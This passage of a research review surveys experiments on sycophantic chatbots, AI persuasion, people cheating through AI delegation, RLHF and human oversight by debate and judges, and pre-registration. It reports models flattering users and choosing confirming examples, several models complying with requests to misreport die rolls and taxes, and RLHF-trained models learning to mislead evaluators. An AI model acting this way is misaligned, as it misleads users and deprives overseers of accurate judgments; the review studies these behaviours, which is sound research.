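Neither a friendly tone nor the supposed author made a significant difference to either outcome. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated its author's morals 1.09 points higher. But flattery swayed them no more than it swayed the others, so trusting an adviser less apparently did not protect people from its influence.

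The outcomes in the table are all self-reports of judgments (feeling in the right), intentions (willingness to repair) and attitudes (trust). The closest measure of behavior is a message that participants in the scenario experiments wrote to the other person in an imaginary dispute. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Writing an apology takes more commitment than ticking a box, but nobody sent these messages.

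### Flattery compared with what?

The control AI in these experiments took the opposite side, which makes the results harder to interpret. Let F be the average willingness to repair after flattery, D the average after disapproval, and N the average after talking to a neutral AI. Then:

F − D = (F − N) + (N − D)

In the live chat experiment, the estimate of F − D was −0.49. The experiment can't show how much of that difference came from the harm done by flattery (F − N) and how much from the effect of being told that one was wrong (N − D). Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Their labelers also had trouble telling neutral replies from approving ones.

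Whether the effect is harmful depends on who was right in the conflict. In the scenarios, the flattering reply contradicted the judgment of many readers, so it plausibly made participants' views less accurate. But in the live chat, nobody had judged the conflicts independently. Some participants had probably behaved well, and the disapproving AI would have given them bad advice. The live chat is therefore good evidence that an AI's opinion changes people's views of their own conflicts, but the evidence that flattery makes those views less accurate comes mostly from the scenarios.

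An unmodified model is not a neutral control either, because it already leans toward agreeing with users. On one of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, a neutral model would match the user's stated view half the time. The unmodified model matched it 71.7% of the time, and the accuracy-first version 54.8%. An experiment that uses an ordinary chatbot as its control therefore compares strong flattery with milder flattery. This comparison is useful to a company considering a more agreeable product, but it will tend to understate the effect of flattery.

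Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral AI in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply without instructions to take a side, then removed any remaining validation in response to a second request. Using this control, they tested 592 people who had each named someone they would normally ask for advice. After a conversation with the flattering AI, participants expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26).

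These numbers are Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small, means that about 58% of the higher-scoring group scores above the other group's average.

An additional experiment with 1,099 people was more directly about quarrels. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the flattering AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who had talked to the neutral AI. This suggests that disapproval may account for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. The evidence is indirect, because blaming someone less is not the same as being willing to apologize.

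### Three weeks of flattery

A single conversation is weak evidence of how a chatbot affects people who confide in it every few days, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. They assigned participants to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. The AI groups had 12 conversations about personal problems. The researchers chose topics where the AI's approval might do harm, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep.

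The trial had four main outcomes. The flattering and neutral AIs did not differ significantly in their effects on three of them: how well people felt other humans understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and whether they rated themselves above average. The fourth was whether people would rather take a personal problem to their assigned AI or to friends and family. People still leaned towards friends and family, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale in the flattering group than in the neutral group (d = 0.19).

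The finding in the paper's title, that human interaction becomes less satisfying, comes from a measure the researchers registered as exploratory. Average satisfaction with social life was 5.51 out of 7 in the flattering group and 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20). People in the flattering group did not report spending less time with others. Participants without AI completed only the first and last surveys, so their responses cannot be used to determine whether flattery lowered satisfaction during the three weeks or the neutral AI raised it. The result is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test in another trial, but weaker evidence than the shift in whom people would ask for advice.

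In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly to all three AIs without knowing which was which, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the one third expected if all three were equally popular. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

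### A task with a right answer

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a puzzle with a correct answer, which personal quarrels rarely have. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them. The AI then gave more examples. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "even numbers rising by two".

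The paper starts with a mathematical argument that an agreeable AI can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose 1,000 people each think the narrow rule is 70% likely and the true rule 30% likely. 700 of them guess the narrow rule and 300 guess the true rule, and the AI gives each person an example that fits their guess. Every example of the narrow rule rises by two, and suppose one in ten examples of the true rule does too.

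The 700 people who guess the narrow rule all see something like 20, 22, 24. So do 30 of the 300 who guess the true rule. The other 270 see something like 10, 4, 22 and know that the narrow rule is wrong. For the 730 people whose example rises by two, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the narrow rule a probability of 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1), or 96%. The average belief in the narrow rule across all 1,000 people is 0.73 × 0.96, or 70%, the same as before they saw the examples. The group is no closer to the truth on average, but most people in it are now almost certain of a false rule. If the AI had ignored their guesses and picked examples of the true rule at random, 900 of the 1,000 would have seen that the narrow rule was wrong.

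Batista and Griffiths prove this in general. If h is a possible rule, d₀ the first evidence and d₁ the AI's example, then:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

The average belief is the same before and after the example. People mistakenly treat the example as independent evidence, when the AI chose it to match their guess.

For the experiment, 557 people did the puzzle with GPT-5.1, which behaved differently in each of five groups. Four of them show the pattern:

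| What the AI did | Found the rule | Change in confidence (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave random examples of the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Gave examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave examples that fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Behaved as usual, without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The success rates do not depend on what participants thought of the AI or of themselves. The design also includes both kinds of control. An AI that opposed the user's guess seems to have helped less than one that ignored it, perhaps because an example picked to refute one wrong guess gives little information about the next.

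The evidence is stronger for confidence than for accuracy. Batista and Griffiths predicted that fewer people would find the rule when shown examples that fit their guess than when shown examples that contradicted it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The fivefold gap between random examples and the unmodified model was highly significant, but the comparison was exploratory. About 16% of the random-example group never gave a final confidence rating, a larger share than in any other group. Even if all of them had become 100 points more confident, the group's average confidence would still have fallen by more than 30 points.

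In the remaining group, the AI praised people's thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to give. In this group, 11.8% of people found the rule, about twice the rate with the unmodified model. Praise didn't visibly hurt performance in this task, and the choice of examples seems to have mattered more. A company that only toned down its chatbot's praise might therefore leave the more harmful part of sycophancy in place.

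### Warning labels

Some legislators have proposed warning users about chatbots instead of changing the chatbots' behavior. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited 2,800 people to test this and analyzed the answers of 2,610. Everyone discussed a real conflict with the same flattering AI, which used the prompt from the earlier live chat. One group saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners. The first stated that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

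The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels lowered trust in the AI's morals (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and made people see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. None of the labels significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. This fits the earlier experiment in which people trusted a supposed AI less than a supposed human but were swayed just as much.

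The title still overstates the findings. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below d = 0.15 would be too small to matter, and that they would count a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out a larger improvement. For the label about agreeing too much, the intervals allow a drop of 0.19 in feeling right and a rise of 0.17 in willingness to repair, so by the trial's standard it might have helped on either outcome. The strongest label was ineffective by that standard at increasing willingness to repair, where the interval allows a rise of at most 0.09, but it may have reduced feeling right by up to 0.20. The possible benefits above 0.15 are about as large as the changes in trust that the researchers detected.

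The trial also had no group that used a less flattering AI, so it cannot show how much the flattery influenced people, or how much of that influence a label could remove. It again measured only self-reports and intentions, so nobody knows whether a label would lead more people to apologize.

### Taking the AI away

All these experiments change an AI's behavior while people keep using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues instead had people stop using AI in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026). Between May and July 2026, they assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group served as the control and otherwise used AI as usual. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

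This trial monitored participants' behavior more closely than the others did. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from a phone. Based on this monitoring and participants' own reports, 81% of those who finished the two weeks without AI complied fully.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the control group (p = 0.03). The researchers had planned their sample to detect an effect about three times as large. The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and social support, but their mood and working hours did not change significantly. In written answers, 7.7% mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes.

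These results do not conflict with the three-week sycophancy trial, in which flattery did not affect time spent with others. Both groups in that comparison had access to an AI, which may replace some contact with people whether or not the AI flatters them.

Other explanations remain possible. Participants knew they had given up AI and could guess why the surveys asked about their social lives. The 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn $5.71. In the control group, 74% completed the final survey of the two-week period, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed. Zhao and colleagues registered a main analysis that compared only the first and last surveys, but later changed it to use all five. They report that an analysis closer to the original plan, with an adjustment for dropouts, gave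 similar estimates.

A follow-up two weeks later shows why it matters whether an outcome is self-reported or recorded. People from the 14-day group reported using AI much less than the control group did. But among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. Perhaps people who had given up AI overestimated how much their habits had changed. The 14-day group also still reported less loneliness, but there are no similar records to check this against.

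### Comparing many models at once

Most of these experiments tested one model and a few prompts. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 participants, enough to compare 19 models on 707 political issues. British adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to an AI instructed to persuade them, then rated the statements again. The control group had no persuasive conversation. A model's effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards, in points on the scale.

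The researchers randomly drew one of eight persuasion strategies for each conversation, so they could use the same conversations to compare both strategies and models. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, adding 2.29 points to the effect of a prompt that only told it to be persuasive. Giving the AI personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. An experiment with a few hundred people could not have distinguished an effect this small from zero.

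Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Random assignment cannot establish that size was the reason, because larger models also differ in other ways, including the training that companies give them after the initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave a set of openly available models the same later training, and found a similar gain of 1.8 points. Among models that companies had given their own later training, size had no reliable effect, and two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points.

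The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the AI produced at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Choosing replies this way made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. This suggests that a political campaign would not need the largest model to persuade people effectively.

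These experiments measured self-reported opinions on a scale, and none observed how participants voted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift in opinion. The researchers also checked 466,769 factual claims made by the AIs and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the claims less accurate. They could have measured accuracy with a benchmark, but they needed human participants to show that the less accurate models were changing more minds.

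The control group had no persuasive conversation, so the results do not directly show whether AI persuades voters more than the campaigning they already encounter. Earlier studies compared their results with those of separate experiments on political advertisements, which involved different people and issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses standard campaign advertisements as the comparison condition for newer models and concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to such advertisements.

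## What have experiments shown about how people train, instruct and judge AI?

People also influence AI by rating the answers that companies use to train it, telling it what to do, and deciding whether to accept what it produces. Alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, therefore depends partly on how people behave. For example, even a perfectly obedient system will cheat if its user wants it to.

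Surveys are weak evidence of how fair or honest people are, since people can claim to be either without losing money. Economists prefer games with real payoffs, in which participants lose money by being fair or gain it by lying. People's opinions don't always match what they do when money is at stake. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Participants preferred an AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind of advice changed how much they donated. The researchers had pre-registered the checks they used to exclude inattentive participants and bots.

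### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player accepts, both get their share, and if not, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the game to test whether people behave differently when they know that an AI will learn from them. Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI as the proposer and half with another person. In each round, the proposer offered them between $1 and $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted offers of up to $3 as unfair. They randomly assigned 110 people to be told that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session. A webcam icon reminded this group of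 the training in every round. The 103 people in the control group were told nothing about training.

At the end, the computer picked one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of the participant's earnings from it. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if the computer picked that round, or about 0.6 cents on average. The later session's bonus was 15%, so by then participants had a reason to want a generous AI.

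People who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did (p = 0.01), but treated fair offers about the same. Some may have done this to increase their own later bonus, so a second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group also rejected more unfair offers than the control group (p < 0.001), and did not differ significantly from people who were training an AI for themselves. Treiman and colleagues pre-registered both experiments. They acknowledge that participants may have acted in the hope that others would return the favor.

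The same team later reported five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024). Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, WashU. After playing once, participants could return for another session, knowing that their choices would not train anything. Those who had trained an AI earlier still played differently. The researchers conclude that the new behavior had become a habit, but participants might also have remembered how they played before and wanted to be consistent.

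### What the change would teach a model

Suppose an AI learns how often people accept each offer and then makes the most profitable one. If it offers x dollars out of 10, and p(x) is the share of people who accept, its expected profit is:

(10 − x) × p(x)

In an invented example, an AI proposes how to split $10 with people, 70% of whom normally accept $3 and 95% of whom accept $5. Offering $3 earns the AI $4.90 on average and offering $5 earns it $4.75, so it will offer $3. If people who know they are training the AI accept $3 only 55% of the time, the lower offer earns $3.85, and this moderate change in the training data is enough to make the AI switch to an even split.

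Treiman and colleagues see this as a problem for any algorithm meant to learn people's preferences without bias, but whether it is one depends on what the AI is for. A model that predicts what shoppers will buy needs data on how they normally behave. But if a model is supposed to treat people fairly, the choices people make when they know they are teaching it may be better training data than their ordinary choices.

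People don't always teach AI to be fair, though. In 2016, Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. The participants in the ultimatum game didn't know how the AI would use their choices. An AI trained to imitate the responders, rather than to make them offers, would have learned to reject more deals.

The effect may also depend on how much attention people pay to the training. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could consent to AI training and read about how it would use their data. Most consented without reading, and they played like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. But reading was voluntary, so they may have cared more about fairness from the start. A second experiment found that a detailed notice changed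 behavior about as much as a brief one.

If this pattern holds, people who click past a consent notice will distort training data less than hired raters do, because the raters' task constantly reminds them that they are training a model. The abstracts of the 2024 and 2026 papers do not mention pre-registration, so the 2023 experiments are the strongest evidence that people change their behavior.

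### Telling a machine to cheat

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who give orders to a machine. Participants all saw the same ten die rolls, which added up to 35, and earned one cent for each point reported, whether or not the report was true. An honest report therefore paid 35 cents, and the biggest possible lie paid 60.

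The researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report die rolls themselves or to have a machine report them, with one of three ways of instructing the machine. The machines were simple but real algorithms, in keeping with the rule in economics against deceiving participants.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | 95% |
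| A machine following rules | Chose what to report for each number on the die | about 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In another experiment, 801 new people could choose whether to use the machine. About half of those with the choice did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the table.

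Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who turns a dial toward profit can leave the details to the machine and feel less responsible than someone who has to spell out the lie in a rule, such as reporting every 1 as a 6. They had predicted the low honesty when people gave examples or set goals, but not the drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. They had also expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but this did not happen.

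The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who chose a setting at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing it, and anyone who moved the dial one notch toward profit counted as a partial cheat. The main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial. Participants in the control group copied the rolls accurately, so few people can have been careless, but the unfamiliar dial may have confused some people.

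### Asking a person or asking a chatbot

People usually instruct chatbots in ordinary language, as they would a human assistant. In the next part of the research, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine to report die rolls for them. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the people who wrote them, which was similar to the share among people who wrote explicit rules. Participants did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from humans.

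Another 975 people then carried out the instructions. They could earn 5 cents for each report that matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. Many refused anyway, whereas GPT-4 nearly always complied. Three other models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) also complied with most requests for full cheating.

Köbis and colleagues repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. On average, they told human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. Across the two games, human agents complied with roughly 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, and the AI models complied with roughly 60% to 95%.

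The paper's title is accurate if the alternative to using AI is doing the task oneself. If the alternative is asking another person, the experiments show little difference in what people request but a large difference in what they get. The most effective remedy was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions forbidding the model to misreport, which a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to add.

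The researchers pre-registered all their studies with human participants. The models came out in 2023 and 2024, so their compliance is weak evidence of how newer models would respond. Researchers can give the same instructions to a newer model without recruiting more participants.

### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a chatbot's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters can't tell correct answers from convincing wrong ones, the chatbot may become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

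*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared how accurately people judged whether a model's answers were correct before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The share of wrong judgments rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task, which is worse than guessing, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on a programming task. The trained models won more approval without necessarily being right more often, and evaluators accepted more of their wrong answers. Models trained on a reward without the same flaws misled people far less often, so the increase in errors seems to come from rewarding approval that the answers didn't deserve rather than from RLHF itself.

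### Judges who defer to the model

Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person chooses between them, was supposed to help with this problem. Two studies from 2024 gave mixed results. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Kenton and colleagues used AI models as judges and found that, when the debaters had no such extra information, debate was not consistently better than asking the judge directly.

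In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested human judges in a more ordinary situation, where the judge sees a model's answer and knows that the model is usually right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban, first alone and then after questioning an OpenAI model. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting all of the model's answers.

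Half of the participants also read arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they helped participants when the model was wrong, which is when a judge is most useful.

The second study gave people much more time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, and half also got a list of points to check, written by the same model. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74% (p = 0.19), while GPT-4 alone was right 75% of the time. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues pre-registered both studies.

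Some arithmetic shows why judges find it hard to improve on a good model. Let m be the share of answers the model gets right, r the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and c the share of wrong answers that the judge corrects. The judge's accuracy is mr + (1 − m)c. This is higher than m only if:

c > (1 − r) × m ÷ (1 − m)

When the model is right 75% of the time, a judge raises accuracy only if they correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject right ones. At 95%, the ratio must exceed 19. A judge with a fixed ability to spot errors will therefore eventually lower accuracy as the model improves. Oversight could still be worthwhile if the errors it catches are dangerous enough to justify many false alarms.

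People can also trust a model too little. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), participants answered questions together with an AI and systematically relied on it less than they should have. Telling them to be more skeptical would have made this worse.

### Debate with human judges in 2025 and 2026

Two newer experiments had more encouraging results for debate. Both compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Among people with mainstream views on the pandemic, consultancy lowered accuracy by 7.5 points.

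In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028), while with consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

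The gain of 16 points looks large partly because the debate group started below chance. After hearing the arguments, the groups differed by only about nine points. With roughly 100 people in each of five conditions, random variation could easily produce that difference. The paper's main text describes random assignment to subtopics, but does not make clear whether people were also randomly assigned to debate or consultancy. It does not mention pre-registration.

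Combining several judges' opinions seemed to help. When Carro and colleagues weighted judges' votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

These results are compatible with the failures that Recchia and colleagues found, because the two studies made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues' consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always trusted it would be right only 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues' model was right 75% of the time, which is much harder to beat. So even if debate is better than listening to an advocate who is often wrong, it may not be better than accepting a good model's answer.

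In Carro and colleagues' data, Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debater, judged about 85% of the statements correctly before reading any debate, far more than the human judges did after the debates. For questions like these, asking a model would have worked better than holding a debate. Debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the model's answer, and these experiments only approximate such cases by telling an honest model to defend a false statement.

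Of these experiments with judges, only those by Recchia and colleagues have a confirmed pre-registration. Selective analysis is therefore less of a concern for the evidence that simple aids failed than for the evidence that debate worked.

### What paid games leave out

Paid games record what people do when their choices affect their pay, and behavior in some of these games predicts behavior elsewhere. Köbis and colleagues cite research linking cheating on die rolls to fare-dodging on public transportation and deceptive sales practices. But in these experiments, lying about the dice earned at most 25 cents, and turning down an unfair split cost at most 15 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is involved, so fewer might pay to teach an AI fairness if it cost them a day's wages.

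Professional raters also work under different conditions. They follow written guidelines, rate similar answers for weeks, and can lose their jobs if a supervisor finds their work poor. Guidelines might stop them from teaching the model their own idea of fairness, but repetition might encourage this, since the changed behavior in the ultimatum game lasted into another session.

Accountability could likewise change how people instruct machines. An employee who sets an AI agent a profit target may have to explain the results to an auditor, but participants in the die-roll game didn't have to explain anything. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. The prospect of leaving evidence would discourage explicit orders to cheat more than vague ones, which reveal little about the person's intent.

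Alekseev and Strobel call experiments with a purpose-built AI "stylized" because researchers give up realism for control. They recommend combining types of experiment when no single type fits the question. Köbis and colleagues did this by moving from simple algorithms to commercial models, but their participants were still members of the public playing for cents.

Recchia and colleagues' second study came closest to real rating work. Its freelancers earned at least $840 each and recorded their screens so the researchers could check how they worked. The rules allowed them to delegate the work, and one did. The first wave received no bonus for correct answers, while the second received $15 for each one. Participants who weren't given the list of points to check were 74% accurate in both waves. This is only weak evidence that the bonus made no difference, because the researchers also changed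 the instructions and did not randomly assign people to the waves. A company that employs raters could run a better test by randomly varying how often supervisors audit their work and counting how many convincing wrong answers the raters approve.

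## What does pre-registration prevent, and what does it leave open?

Suppose an AI has no effect on people, and researchers test for one at the conventional 5% level. They still have a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. If they run k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is:

1 − 0.95^k

If a treatment has no effect, the chance that at least one of several independent tests gives a p-value below 0.05 is 23% for five tests and 64% for 20. A team that measures five outcomes and would report only a significant one therefore has almost a one in four chance of finding a false positive to publish, and its readers would see only that result.

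Tests in the same study are rarely independent. People who trust a chatbot more also tend to want to use it again, so those two measures often rise or fall together, and the true chance of a false positive is lower than the formula gives, though still above 5%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, so with five tests the threshold for each is 0.01. But readers can only apply it if they know how many tests the researchers ran, and a registered plan is the best way to find out.

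Researchers can also fool themselves with a single test if they choose it after looking at the data. The analysis may seem sensible, but they might have chosen another had the data been different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the garden of forking paths.

### Choices that AI studies add

In any experiment, researchers decide whom to exclude, when to stop recruiting and which outcome matters most. When the experiment involves an AI model, they also choose the model version, the system prompt, the settings that control how random the replies are, and what to do when the model refuses to answer. If an AI model scores the participants' answers, they make the same choices again for the scorer. Three scoring models, four scoring prompts, two ways of handling unclear answers and two exclusion rules allow 48 possible analyses of the same data.

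In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked 20 models to judge whether people or AI had written 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the right answer was presumably "people" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none as AI-written when it read them one at a time, but 11 to 13 when it read them in batches of ten. A researcher hoping to find AI-written reviews could have got that result by changing the batch size.

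Few researchers have a principled reason for the prompt they use. According to *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026), some adapt guidelines written for human annotators, some borrow from earlier papers, and some test several prompts, which only identifies the best of those they tested. One team kept asking the model until it answered with a number.

In experiments with people, researchers can get a desired result more easily by changing the scoring than by changing the treatment. Testing another system prompt requires recruiting more participants, but rescoring saved conversations takes almost no effort. A plan that describes the chatbot in detail but leaves the scoring open therefore still lets researchers try several scoring methods and report the one they prefer.

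### What a useful plan contains

A good plan is specific enough that two people working independently with the same data would run the same analysis. "We will exclude inattentive participants" could be applied in dozens of ways, so a good plan states the exact rule, such as "we will exclude anyone who fails two of the three attention checks." Kelly and colleagues want researchers to name a single main outcome, the sample size, the exclusion rules and the smallest effect that would matter in practice. If a measure has to change during the study, they want results reported for both the old and the new version.

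Vaccaro recommends recording the model's exact version ("gpt-4-0125-preview", not "GPT-4") and the date of access, because a company can change a model without changing its name. The plan should also include every prompt word for word, since small changes in wording can alter the replies. Vaccaro wrote this advice for experiments without human participants, but it applies equally to experiments in which people talk to the model.

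### Where researchers register

AsPredicted is the simplest of the common registries. Researchers answer nine questions and receive a time-stamped document, which stays private until an author publishes it. Nobody can change it once it is published, as the German economics library ZBW explains in *Three in One for Open Science* (2025). The site's founders, Uri, Joe and Leif (2015), argued on their blog when they launched it that a registration restricts reviewers, not researchers. Researchers can still run any other analysis, provided they say they hadn't planned it.

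OSF, which now hosts more than 100,000 public registrations, accepts both short forms and long documents. The American Economic Association (AEA) runs a registry for randomized experiments, where economists often attach a detailed pre-analysis plan. One such plan, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, describes a term-long trial of Google's Gemini in physics and chemistry lessons at a network of schools in Lucknow, India. Students take tests before and after the trial.

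| | What researchers submit | Who can see it | Scientific review before the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AsPredicted | Answers to nine questions | Private until an author publishes it | No |
| OSF | A short form or a longer document | Public, or private for up to four years | No |
| AEA registry | A description of the trial, often with an analysis plan | Public | No |
| Registered report | Methods and analysis plan, sent to a journal | The journal's reviewers, later everyone | Yes |

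In a registered report, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, reviewers judge the question and the methods before the researchers collect any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This removes much of the incentive to hunt for a significant result, and reviewers can fix a bad design before the experiment starts.

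A registered report also takes months. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that AI companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and its planned release. Registered reports are better suited to lasting questions about people, such as whether flattery makes them less willing to apologize.

"Pre-registered" can also mean registered at different stages of a study. AsPredicted's form, in the version on OSF (*Preregistration Template from AsPredicted.org*), asks whether any data already exist. It discourages the answer "yes" but offers "It's complicated". EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans* only requires researchers to write the plan before the analysis, so a plan can count even if all the data have already been collected.

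### How the Boston trial's plan changed

Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main outcome than novices with only the internet. Before the participants started work, they filed a registration on AsPredicted that specified a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit from AI. They also registered in advance how they would randomly assign participants to groups. The random numbers came from a public service run by NIST, the US standards institute, at times fixed beforehand, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split.

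The researchers registered the detailed statistical plan after the trial had begun but before the analysts learned which participants had access to AI. The plan replaced the original test, an approximation that is unreliable when few participants succeed, with Fisher's exact test, which does not have this problem.

The researchers also changed the criteria for success. On the second day, they added an easier standard for measuring liquids so that more people could move on to the other tasks. Before anyone had submitted DNA, they reduced the required amount from five micrograms to one because the supplied kits could not yield more. After the laboratory work ended but before unblinding, they cut the threshold for producing a virus from 100 billion to 20 billion copies per milliliter. They explain that participants had received too little DNA to reach the original threshold and that they based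 the new one on what their own staff could achieve.

If the blinding held, lowering the threshold after the work was finished was no more likely to favor one group than the other. The analysts could see at most how many samples passed overall, so they could not have known which group would gain from the change. Without blinding, the change would be suspicious, especially since producing the virus was part of the main outcome. Readers can accept the late statistical plan for the same reason they can accept the new threshold.

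The 12% of people without AI and 18% with AI who "produced a virus" passed an easier test than the researchers had originally planned. A reader who wants to know how often novices can do this work, and not just whether AI helps, would need the results at both thresholds.

### Which of the trial's results to accept

The main result deserves the most trust, because the researchers chose the outcome measure before the trial began and made later changes while blinded. It supports the conclusion that the trial found no benefit on the full set of core tasks, but it doesn't establish that there was none.

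The result for keeping cells alive is harder to judge. The p-value was 0.059 among all participants and 0.025 among those who attended nearly every session. The first is more reliable, since dropouts can make the second misleading. The second analysis leaves out 12 people without AI and 13 with it, though two people in each excluded group had succeeded at the task, so the exclusions at least look balanced. Hong and colleagues had planned it as a supporting analysis, so it is legitimate to report, but it doesn't replace the analysis of all participants.

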